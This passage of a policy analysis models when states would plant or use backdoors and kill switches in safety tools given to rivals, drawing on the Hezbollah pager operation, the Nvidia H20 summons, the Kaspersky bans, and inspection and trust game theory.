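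A careful supplier can reduce the danger by protecting the backdoor with a secret key, and a third state may have trouble reaching a weapon that is not connected to any network. But officials may not take the danger seriously. Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, found that CISA had received a report in June 2022 warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. The agency kept the report secret for four years and did not act on its recommendations. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission it, said his superiors feared that publishing it would harm relations with the phone industry.

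CISA replied that the report lacked the information needed to verify its technical claims. The hackers did not get in through the old signalling protocol that was the report's main subject, although a former official said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Still, a government that was slow to deal with weaknesses in its own phone networks might be even slower to worry about a weakness it had put in another state's missiles.

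### A switch saved for a war

The peacetime rule, which compares yearly gains with yearly risks, does not fit a kill switch in a rival's weapons. Intercepted messages are useful every day, but a kill switch may be worth nothing for decades and then a great deal on a single day.

Let q be the yearly chance of a crisis in which the supplier would use the switch, and V the gain from using it. W is the harm the supplier would suffer from using it, including retaliation and lost trust once everyone knows what it did. As before, h is the yearly chance that someone discovers the backdoor first, and C is the harm that discovery would do to the supplier. Assume the dormant switch doesn't affect the tool's protection, and ignore the small chance that crisis and discovery happen in the same year.

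The crisis comes before discovery with probability q/(q + h), and the supplier then gains V − W. Discovery comes first with probability h/(q + h), and the supplier loses C. The switch is worth inserting if

q(V − W)/(q + h) − hC/(q + h) > 0.

The denominators cancel, which leaves

**V > W + (h/q)C.**

The ratio h/q is the expected number of discoveries per crisis. If q is 1% and h is 2%, a state that planted many such switches would, on average, have two discovered for each one it used, so the gain from each use has to outweigh the harm from two discoveries. If q and h stay constant, the discount rate drops out, as it did in the peacetime rule.

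The table keeps C at $10 billion. It compares a case where W, the added cost of using the switch, is $10 billion with one where W is zero because war has already made the supplier's reputation worthless.

| Yearly chance of crisis (q) | Yearly chance of discovery (h) | Chance that the crisis comes first | V must exceed, if W is $10 billion | V must exceed, if W is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% | $30 billion | $20 billion |
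| 1% | 0.5% | 67% | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | 2% | 71% | $14 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.2% | 2% | 9% | $110 billion | $100 billion |

Even if war leaves the supplier with no reputation to lose by the time it uses the switch, discovery could have damaged its reputation during the years of waiting, which is why $20 billion of the threshold remains in the first row. A supplier that expects war soon therefore has much less to fear from discovery than one that expects a long peace.

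These thresholds are low compared with what is at stake in a major war. If such a war would cost the supplier $5 trillion, a switch that reduced the damage by 1% would be worth $50 billion, more than the $30 billion threshold in the first row. If C also includes the $50 billion of safety that the supplier loses when a suspicious rival discards the tool, C rises to $60 billion and the threshold to $130 billion, which is still only 2.6% of the cost of the war. When the military advantage is worth hundreds of billions, a reputation worth billions can outweigh it only if discovery is far more likely than a crisis.

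A kill switch is worth less than this suggests, for several reasons. The supplier can't test it on the rival's weapons without risking discovery, and by the time war comes the rival may have replaced the device or cut off the signal. If the switch has only a one in five chance of working, the gain from a working switch has to be five times as large, or $150 billion in the first row. Commanders may also refuse to build a plan around it. The Washington Post reported that during the Israeli debate over the booby-trapped pagers Hezbollah was carrying by 2024, one political official objected to escalating in Lebanon while "counting on a toy".

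If a switch disabled nine-tenths of a rival's nuclear missiles, the rival might fire the remaining tenth before losing those too. W could then be larger than any plausible V, and a sensible government would not use the switch. This reason for restraint doesn't apply to conventional weapons like drone swarms or air defences, where disabling most of the enemy's equipment is a large advantage. A lock for nuclear missiles may therefore be safer for a recipient to accept than a monitor for drones, even though the missiles matter more.

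### When to use a hidden capability

Axelrod and Iliev studied a related problem, in which a state already has a way into a rival's computers and must choose when to use it, knowing that using it may reveal it to the rival.

Two probabilities describe the capability. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state holds back. The stakes vary unpredictably from year to year, and the state picks a threshold and acts only when they reach it. If p is the chance of reaching the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when that happens, and w the value today of a dollar next year, the capability is worth

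**pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].**

A higher threshold raises G but lowers p. The best threshold is the one that makes the whole expression largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets the stakes from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and S at half of P. If P is 10%, the state should act at once whatever the roll, because the capability will soon be gone. If P is 100%, it should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting is better when using a capability reveals it, when an unused one lasts, and when the largest stakes are rare and enormous.

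A kill switch in a rival's weapons meets all these conditions. Using it reveals it, so S is close to zero, and with h at 2%, P is 98%. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which resembles international politics more than a die does, the best policy under the formula is to wait for 32. If P fell to 50%, the best threshold would drop to 8. An eavesdropping channel has high stealth, so its owner can use it every day, which fits how the owners of Crypto AG behaved.

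The paper also gives a rough figure for how long an unused weakness lasts. Over three years, other people independently rediscovered about 3% to 5% of the flaws that researchers had found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That is 1% to 2% a year, close to the 2% used above. The figure predates AI tools that find thousands of flaws, so it's probably too low for ordinary code today. It may still be about right for things that AI is bad at searching.

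States sometimes use an advantage when, according to the model, they should wait. In 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China halted exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. China then supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then paid for mines elsewhere so that China could not do it again. China had used up a lasting advantage on a minor quarrel, and Axelrod and Iliev think it would have done better to save it. A recipient therefore cannot assume that a supplier will save a kill switch for a world war.

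One complaint, made in a post on a University of Kent blog, is that the model's users must guess probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. The same problem applies to V, W and q in the wartime inequality. A government can't work out what to do from either formula, but it can use both to see which guesses matter most.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state that loses an unused capability loses only the capability. That is reasonable for a hacker who finds someone else's mistake, since the victim fixes the flaw and may never learn who knew about it. But a supplier whose own tool contains the flaw also incurs the penalty C, which the inequality counts for every year of waiting.

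### The pagers in Lebanon

Israel's operation against Hezbollah is the clearest known case of a state holding a backdoor in reserve and then using it once. The walkie-talkies Israel began supplying in 2015 contained a transmitter, which let Israel listen to Hezbollah, and a hidden explosive. According to The Washington Post, Israel only listened for nine years and kept the explosives for a future crisis. Former officers of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, said in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* that Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of the devices.

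In 2022 Mossad began developing a pager as well. Its only hidden function was to explode, and it could not track or record anyone. Because Hezbollah would never have bought equipment from Israel or an Israeli ally, Mossad made the pagers itself and sold them under a licence from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company that knew nothing about the plan. Shell companies hid the manufacturer. Hezbollah already trusted the saleswoman, who didn't know whom she was working for. By September 2024 about 5,000 pagers were in use.

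Israeli officials told the Post that Hezbollah had taken some pagers apart and might have X-rayed them, without finding the explosive. One Hezbollah technician came to suspect the walkie-talkies, and Israel killed him with a drone earlier in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*. A government at peace with its recipient cannot lower h by killing a technician who becomes suspicious.

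On 11 September Israel learned that Hezbollah had sent some of the devices to Iran for examination. Mossad had planned to set off the pagers at the start of an all-out war, but Israel's leaders decided to do it before Hezbollah found out. *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (Axios, 2024) quotes an American official who described Israel's reasoning as "use it or lose it". The pagers exploded on 17 September and the walkie-talkies the next day. CBS counted about 30 dead, including two children, and around 3,000 injured.

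Israel accepted that it could use the pagers only once and that the operation would certainly be exposed. "We can't use the pagers again," one of the former officers told CBS News, adding that Mossad had already moved on to something else. L'Orient Today reported that Prime Minister Netanyahu said publicly in November that he had approved the operation. In the inequality, C was close to zero because Hezbollah already regarded Israel as an enemy and had no cooperation to withdraw. The condition for inserting the explosives was therefore roughly V > W, and Israel judged that the blow was worth the retaliation.

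The inequality leaves out the danger that arises when a supplier believes discovery is imminent and it can no longer keep the switch in reserve. If it does nothing, it loses C. If it uses the switch, it gets V − W, where W already includes the loss of trust. Using the switch is therefore better whenever V > W − C. With W and C both at $10 billion, any gain would be enough. A high exposure cost makes a state less willing to insert a backdoor, but more willing to use one it is about to lose. Outside a war, W would usually be much higher, because disabling another state's weapons could start one, and the supplier might prefer to deny everything. In a tense period, W − C could be small, and a recipient's decision to take a suspect lock apart could bring on the attack it feared.

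The people who decide whether to insert a backdoor may also differ from those who decide whether to use it. The Post reported that most of Israel's top elected officials did not know about the pagers until 12 September, five days before the explosions. They debated whether detonating them would lead to a wider war, but thousands of people were already carrying the devices, and the inspection in Iran left little time to decide.

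### A covert sale and an open gift

The pager operation is poor evidence about how governments would treat an openly offered safety tool, because Mossad was protected mainly by Hezbollah not knowing who had made the pagers. A government that finds a hidden switch in a lock given to it by a rival already knows who supplied the lock. In the earlier chain of probabilities, the supplier had a 2% chance a year of suffering the full penalty, partly because the recipient had only an even chance of identifying the culprit. If the recipient knows the culprit from the start, that chance doubles to 4%. The supplier can still call the switch a mistake, or blame a subcontractor or a hacker, so knowing who supplied the tool doesn't establish that the fault was deliberate.

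The recipient of an open gift also knows whom to suspect before it switches the tool on. Hezbollah, by contrast, examined its pagers believing they came from a Taiwanese brand. A defence ministry that receives a lock for its missiles from its main adversary would assign its best engineers to inspect it and might keep them on it for years.

An open supplier also has more to lose. Israel can replace a Mossad shell company that is exposed, but a government caught rigging a safety tool endangers every other safety arrangement it has with that rival, and probably some with other states. One of the former Mossad officers recalled with satisfaction that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners after the explosions. That kind of fear would work against a state that wants its rival to install safety equipment.

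Supplying a tool openly has not always deterred a state from using it to spy. The NSA officially contributed Dual_EC to a public standard, and the United States supplied the UN's radio relays in Iraq under its own name. In both cases the supplier could hope that the hidden part would pass for ordinary engineering.

A state's open offer of help is mild evidence of honesty if the state could instead have sold its rival rigged parts through a front company. It could do this with pagers, radios and commercial chips, which armed groups and armies buy from private suppliers. But a state normally builds the innermost parts of a nuclear weapon itself, so an open offer to help make the weapon safer is not evidence of honesty, because it might be a rival's only chance to put its own hardware inside.

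## How suspicion without proof blocks sharing

A government that receives an open offer of help with its missiles, or with the AI that steers its drones, can often accept only a very small risk of a backdoor, so it may turn down a clean tool even from a supplier that fears exposure.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability, in the recipient's judgement, that the tool contains a backdoor. Let G be what the recipient gains from a clean tool, and L what it loses from a rigged one after counting any protection that the rigged tool still provides. The expected value of using the tool is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if

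**p < G/(G + L).**

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the highest probability of a backdoor at which the recipient still gains by using the tool. If G is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The examples in the table are invented.

| Loss from a rigged tool, if a clean one brings a gain of 1 | Acceptance threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Test questions that might deliberately miss a minor fault |
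| 10 | 9% | A monitor that might leak the positions of drones |
| 50 | 2% | A lock that might let the supplier disable one type of missile |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | A lock that might let the supplier disable the whole nuclear force |

For weapons, the loss from a backdoored tool (L) is usually much larger than the gain from a clean one (G). An accidental launch is unlikely in any given year even without a lock, so the lock removes only part of a small risk, while a kill switch hidden in it could make the recipient lose a war.

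G is the improvement over whatever the recipient would otherwise use. If the recipient's own engineers could build a lock with 80% of the benefit, G falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%. A state that can build a comparable tool should therefore refuse a foreign one on much weaker suspicion than a state with no alternative.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines, which the Daily Herald attributes to well-founded suspicion of the company's Western ties. But they also had little need for the machines, since American codebreakers in the early 1950s already found their own ciphers almost impenetrable. The CIA's history suggests that refusing the machines protected them only partly, because American spies learned a great deal about both countries by monitoring their dealings with governments that had bought them.

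### Why the deterrence argument does not reassure the recipient

The supplier knows roughly what a backdoor would be worth to it, but the recipient has to guess. Suppose a backdoor would bring in $100 million a year, the expected cost of exposure is $200 million a year, and tampering would not make the tool less safe. The supplier is then deterred, but the recipient knows only that the gain is between zero and $500 million and the expected cost between zero and $1 billion. If it treats all values in those ranges as equally likely, it puts the chance that the gain exceeds the cost at 25%. It will therefore refuse the tool if the highest chance it accepts is 2%.

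The supplier cannot easily narrow those ranges. To show that a backdoor would add little to its intelligence, it would have to reveal how much it already knows about the recipient's forces. It would also struggle to prove that its diplomats have a say in the decision, which matters because an agency acting alone may bear only a fraction of the damage from exposure.

Even a recipient that finds the deterrence argument fairly convincing may refuse. If it considers each of the five premises 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold is 77%. Suppose it also thinks that a supplier would tamper in only a fifth of the cases where a premise fails. The probability of a backdoor is then about 4.5%, more than twice the threshold.

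A denial does not lower that probability. Suppose the recipient starts with a 10% suspicion, which makes honesty nine times as likely as dishonesty. Suspicion falls below the 2% threshold only when honesty is more than 49 times as likely. The recipient therefore needs evidence that an honest supplier is more than about 5.4 times as likely to produce as a dishonest one (49 divided by 9). Both kinds of supplier would deny having a backdoor, so the ratio for a denial is one. The recipient would learn something only if the supplier refused to deny it.

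The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Only the owners know how good their cars are. If the price is $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

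A suspicious recipient can also drive away honest suppliers by setting unattractive terms for accepting help, such as demands for secrets or trade concessions. A supplier that has backdoored its tool expects to gain from the backdoor, so it will accept worse terms than an honest one. Suppose that 90 of every 100 possible offers are honest and 10 are backdoored. If the demands drive away half of the honest suppliers and none of the others, the share of backdoored tools among the remaining offers rises from 10% to about 18%, which gives the recipient more reason for suspicion.

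This effect is probably weaker for safety tools than for cars. An honest supplier also benefits when its rival has fewer accidents, so it may accept poor terms or give the tool away. But one of Akerlof's remedies, a guarantee, is not available, because no supplier can compensate a state for a lost war the way a dealer can refund the price of a bad car.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his model, a state cooperates only if its trust exceeds a minimum that depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Two trustworthy states can therefore fail to cooperate because one isn't sure enough about the other.

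Kydd's solution is a costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state is willing to take but an untrustworthy one is not. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who accepted a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, and announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops. A Soviet Union planning to attack Western Europe would have given up a lot by taking these steps. A supplier of safety tools needs some equivalent of the troop cuts, because an untrustworthy supplier can deny planting a backdoor as easily as a trustworthy one can. Letting the recipient inspect the tool is the obvious candidate.

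A highly suspicious recipient may also count the offer itself as evidence against the supplier. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down, and because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. They infer the intent to cheat from China's record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. A section that they acknowledge was largely written by an AI model calls multilateral AI governance "an attack vector".

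Past cheating is a sensible reason to start with a high p. But if both an offer to cooperate and a refusal count as signs of bad faith, an honest China could do nothing to lower it. Chinese readers of American proposals can reason the same way.

### What China and Pakistan feared from American locks

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some states and withheld it from others. According to Ding's interviews, potential recipients in China and Pakistan feared that American devices would contain backdoors. Ding, however, gives more weight to a lack of technical contact. Scientists can describe a simple lock in a speech, but to share a complicated one they must work closely together and trust each other enough to discuss it without giving away secrets.

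The two explanations partly overlap, because contact can also lower p: scientists who have worked with a supplier for years know how its engineers think and which of its explanations make sense. Ding's Chinese and Pakistani cases cannot show how much the fear mattered by itself, because Washington was also holding back its more complex technology.

If contact matters, it has to begin long before anyone offers a device. RAND draws this lesson for AI from the PAL case and suggests that later cooperation may depend on expert meetings now. But it also thinks the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and focus on incident reporting and risk-management protocols. That would keep American know-how from leaking, but it would also give up the contact between engineers that Ding considers essential. In nuclear security, the unofficial dialogue that NTI helps run has kept experts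 in contact since 2018.

### The summons over Nvidia's H20 chip

The H20 affair of 2025 shows how quickly suspicion can stop sales without public evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20, an AI chip weaker than its best products, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked sales in April and allowed them again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned the company (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

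The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither is a claim that anyone had found such a feature in an H20.

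American politicians had in fact proposed tracking advanced chips. In May 2025 two members of Congress, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such chips to contain mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The bill had made no progress by the time of the summons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to make sure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Both proposals were aimed at chips that the US government did not want China to have, not the H20, which it had just agreed to let China buy. But a manufacturer that builds a feature into one chip can build it into others, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether tracking would lead to remote shutdown.

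Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer statement a few days later, it distinguished a hidden kill switch from functions such as "find my phone", which the user controls and can decline. The distinction is fair, but it did not help a regulator decide whether the H20 contained a hidden kill switch.

The regulator had also asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia could not fully meet this request, because the designs and test results a company can hand over describe only what it chooses to document. They do not prove that the finished chip contains nothing else.

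The formal penalties were trivial. A summons is not a punishment under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Informal pressure mattered much more. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had been sending companies notices for several weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The advice was strongest for work connected with the government or national security.

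Sales then almost disappeared. In late August Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" problems went away, according to Fortune (2025). It sold $50 million worth, between 1% and 2.5% of that estimate. TrendForce reported that the company's finance chief blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China. Nvidia had also shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but that is much weaker evidence of the summons's effect, because the quarter ended before the summons and the American ban had covered most of it.

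Nvidia could afford the loss, which was less than a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. By November 2026 its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its forecast assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Losses of this kind also weaken deterrence. If exposure would have cost a state $10 billion and suspicion has already cost it $4 billion of that, a proven backdoor can cost only the remaining $6 billion. With a 2% yearly chance of discovery, fear then deters only backdoors worth less than $120 million a year, down from $200 million. This matters only if the recipient keeps buying a little, as China has, because otherwise there is no tool to rig.

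### Kaspersky and other foreign security software

The United States has treated Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, much as China treated Nvidia. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software within 90 days. The case rested mainly on what the Russian government could make the company do. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that allow intelligence agencies to demand the company's help. That December Congress passed a ban that also covered military computers.

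In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to steal secret files from the home computer of an NSA contractor. Kaspersky replied that its program had found American hacking tools on the machine and uploaded them for analysis, as it does with any suspicious file. It said its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, had then ordered staff to delete them. Even if this account is true, an American secret reached Moscow without a backdoor. Antivirus software has to read every file on a computer and send samples to its maker, so its ordinary functions can do much of what a spy would want.

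Kaspersky denied the allegations and offered outsiders its source code to examine. By November 2020 it had also moved the processing of many foreign customers' data to Switzerland. Visitors to its "transparency centres" could build the program from the source code and compare the result with the version on sale. An American official dismissed the centres as "not even a fig leaf", because engineers in Moscow still controlled the updates and could send a malicious one at any time.

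A tool that accepts updates may be clean at inspection and rigged a year later, so the recipient should compare the acceptance threshold with p over the whole period of use. If the chance of a malicious update is 0.5% a year, it reaches about 5% over ten years, and a recipient with a threshold of 2% would refuse the tool even after a perfect inspection. Relations may also worsen in that time, which would raise the yearly chance just when a malicious update would do the most harm.

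Governments drew different conclusions from similar evidence. In December 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments with national security work to avoid Russian antivirus products, but saw no compelling reason to extend this advice to the public. In June 2018 the European Parliament voted by 476 to 151 for a resolution that listed Kaspersky among products "confirmed as malicious". When a Belgian member later asked for the evidence, the European Commission answered that it had none.

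The war in Ukraine then hardened attitudes. In March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency warned that Moscow could force a Russian software maker to take part in an attack, and advised everyone to replace Kaspersky's products. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from sending updates to American customers after September.

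China has since applied similar reasoning on a larger scale. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Officials reportedly feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. These civilian products closely resemble a shared safety tool because they protect the recipient against a real danger and need deep access to its systems to do so.

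A program that monitors a rival's military AI would need similar access. It would have to track what the AI was doing, perhaps be able to stop it, and receive updates as new dangers emerged. Its supplier could expect at least as much suspicion as Kaspersky faced, with far more at stake.

### How to tell fear from a pretext

A government may announce that it fears a backdoor when it really wants to help its own companies or gain something in a negotiation. The acceptance threshold can show what difference this makes. Let I be what the government gains by refusing the tool for these other reasons. It then accepts only if (1 − p)G − pL is greater than I, which means that

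**p < (G − I)/(G + L).**

If G is 1, L is 50 and I is 0.5, the threshold falls from 2% to 1%. If I is as large as G, the threshold is zero, and the government refuses even a tool it knows to be clean. Better evidence can persuade a government that refuses out of fear, but not one that uses suspicion as a pretext. A supplier therefore needs to know which kind of government it is dealing with before it reveals secrets to prove its honesty.

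A government rarely reveals I, but its restrictions can hint at it. If the government fears a backdoor, they should be tightest where a backdoor would do the most damage. Britain's advice on Kaspersky fits this pattern because it singled out departments that handle national security. The notices about the H20 partly fit it. They were strictest for government work, but they also discouraged companies from using the chip for ordinary commercial work, where a backdoor would do less damage and Chinese chipmakers had the most to gain.

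Timing can also reveal a pretext, though less reliably. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) points out that the H20 summons came days after trade talks between the two governments in Stockholm. But it also came shortly after the AI Action Plan recommended location checks. On 21 July, before the plan appeared, China's Ministry of State Security had warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips and recommended Chinese ones for sensitive posts. The dates support both a pretext tied to the trade talks and a real security concern.

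China also had reasons to refuse the H20 that inspecting the chip could not remove. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators found Lutnick's remarks insulting and stepped up their efforts to make companies use domestic chips. The remark also gave China a legitimate security concern, since a country that depends on foreign chips is vulnerable even if none of them has a backdoor.

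Another clue is whether a government that changes its mind can point to an inspection, a new design or some other reason for lowering p, as it should be able to if it had feared a backdoor. In July 2026 China was considering whether to let Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under licences that Chinese officials granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By then Chinese chips dominated the market.

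Beijing seems to have announced no technical finding that cleared Nvidia, which suggests that industrial policy played a large part in the earlier restrictions. A quota does not prove this, however, because a government worried about a kill switch might also ration American chips to limit how much computing it could lose.

A country's military purchases reveal more than its regulators' announcements. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with deep ties to the Chinese armed forces bought H200s in October. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which identified projects and purchases worth over $3 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included state-owned engineering groups and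 ventures backed by local governments. These buyers took a large risk if they believed that Washington could shut the chips down at will.

Even so, they may have had good reasons to trust an H200 more than an H20. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so a backdoor in it would have put few American customers at risk. It sells the H200 worldwide, including to American companies that a kill switch would endanger. A chip smuggled into China is also harder to rig for a particular buyer, because the manufacturer doesn't know where it is going. And a university can run its chips on an isolated network, where a remote command can't reach them.

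In the H20 case, Beijing's fear seems to have been real but moderate, and also convenient. The American proposals for tracking chips gave it grounds for concern. A list compiled by the Hoover Institution (2025) includes news reports from the same month as the notices that the United States was embedding trackers in shipments of AI chips and that China's Xiluodu dam had stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns. But the restrictions on commercial buyers, and the later decision to admit a more powerful chip, are easier to explain as support for Chinese chipmakers.

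Fear seems to have mattered more than commercial advantage in the Kaspersky case. American antivirus companies stood to gain from the ban, but the US government began with its own computers and waited almost seven years before extending the ban to everyone. It also gave a specific reason for rejecting the source code reviews, which Kaspersky could have addressed only by moving control of its updates out of Moscow. The Chinese order of January 2026 is harder to judge. It benefited domestic software companies and came during trade tensions, but Israel had blown up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies sixteen months earlier, which gave any government that bought Israeli technology reason to re-examine it.

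The value of I should usually be smaller for a lock on a nuclear missile than for a chip, because no company hopes to sell millions of such locks. It may be larger for tools that test or monitor AI models, since many firms sell them and governments want their own standards to prevail.

A supplier can get some evidence of whether a recipient fears a backdoor by offering the same safeguard in two forms, a finished device and a written description for building its own. If the recipient accepts the description but refuses the device, it probably fears a backdoor. If it refuses both, a backdoor is unlikely to be its main objection. The test can mislead, because a government may also refuse the description to avoid admitting that its weapons lack the safeguard.

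## Ways to make a backdoor easier to find, and how far they help

A recipient that truly fears a backdoor may change its mind if it can inspect the tool. Inspection makes tampering riskier for the supplier, and a clean result gives the recipient a reason to be less suspicious. But a recipient that will accept only a very small risk needs an inspection that is very likely to find a backdoor if there is one.

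### How good an inspection has to be

Suppose the recipient thinks a tool has a 20% chance of containing a backdoor and will accept it only if inspection brings that chance below 2%. Out of 100 such tools, 20 would have backdoors and 80 would be clean. If the inspectors never raise a false alarm, all 80 clean tools pass. If they catch half of the backdoors, 10 backdoored tools pass too, so a tool that passes still has a 10 in 90 chance of having a backdoor, or 11%. To bring that below 2%, the inspectors have to catch about 92% of the backdoors.

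Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let p be the suspicion before the inspection and d the chance that the inspectors catch a backdoor if there is one. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].**

This falls below an acceptance threshold t only if

**d > 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p].**

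When p is 20% and t is 2%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.0204 × 4, or about 0.92. The table gives the catch rate other recipients would need.

| Suspicion before inspection | Threshold 9% (drone monitor) | Threshold 2% (lock on one missile type) | Threshold 0.1% (lock on the whole nuclear force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No inspection needed | 61% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 11% | 82% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 92% | 99.6% |
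| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |

Current methods fall well short of most of these rates. In the tests on compiled programs, one of OpenAI's models found 46% of the backdoors without a false alarm. A clean result from an inspector that good would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only from 20% to 12%. Two independent inspections that each catch 72% of backdoors would be enough, but inspections are rarely independent, because a backdoor built to escape one method often escapes similar ones.

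The recipient also has to know what share of backdoors its inspectors catch. It can have some of its engineers plant backdoors in copies of the tool and count how many the inspectors find. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 92%, the inspectors would have to find 36 test backdoors in a row. Even then, a foreign intelligence agency may hide backdoors better than the recipient's engineers.

Deterring the supplier can take a less thorough inspection than reassuring the recipient. In the earlier example, a backdoor brought in $400 million a year, with a 2% yearly chance of discovery and an exposure cost of $10 billion. Ignoring discounting, the supplier expected a net gain of $10 billion over the backdoor's life. If the recipient inspects the tool before using it, the supplier gains that $10 billion if the inspection misses the backdoor and loses $10 billion if the inspection catches it,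 so a catch rate above 50% is enough to deter the supplier. But the recipient doesn't know what the backdoor is worth to the supplier, so it can't take much comfort from this. For a kill switch worth $100 billion, the same calculation requires a catch rate of 91%.

### Why a larger exposure cost may only reduce inspection

The earlier model treated the chance of discovery as fixed, but it depends on how hard the recipient looks, and the recipient decides that partly by guessing what the supplier will do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, named this kind of mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver deciding whether to speed, for example, can't treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, because the police are thinking about what drivers will do.

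In a simple inspection game, the supplier either backdoors the tool or leaves it clean, and the recipient either inspects it or doesn't. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Assume for now that an inspection always finds a backdoor. Let k be the cost of inspecting, L the recipient's loss from a backdoor it misses, B the supplier's gain from an undetected backdoor, and C the exposure cost. This k is different from the discounting factor in the earlier model.

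| | Supplier leaves the tool clean | Supplier rigs the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient inspects | Recipient pays k | Recipient pays k, supplier loses C |
| Recipient does not inspect | Nobody gains or loses | Recipient loses L, supplier gains B |

If the supplier always rigged its tools, the recipient would always inspect them, and the supplier would stop. The recipient would then stop inspecting to save money, and the supplier would start again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which the supplier rigs tools and the recipient inspects them unpredictably, each just often enough that the other can't do better by changing its behavior.

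The recipient is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the cost k equals its expected loss, which is L times the probability of rigging. Therefore

**probability of rigging = k/L.**

If i is the probability of inspection, the supplier is indifferent when its expected gain (1 − i)B equals its expected loss iC. Therefore

**probability of inspection = B/(B + C).**

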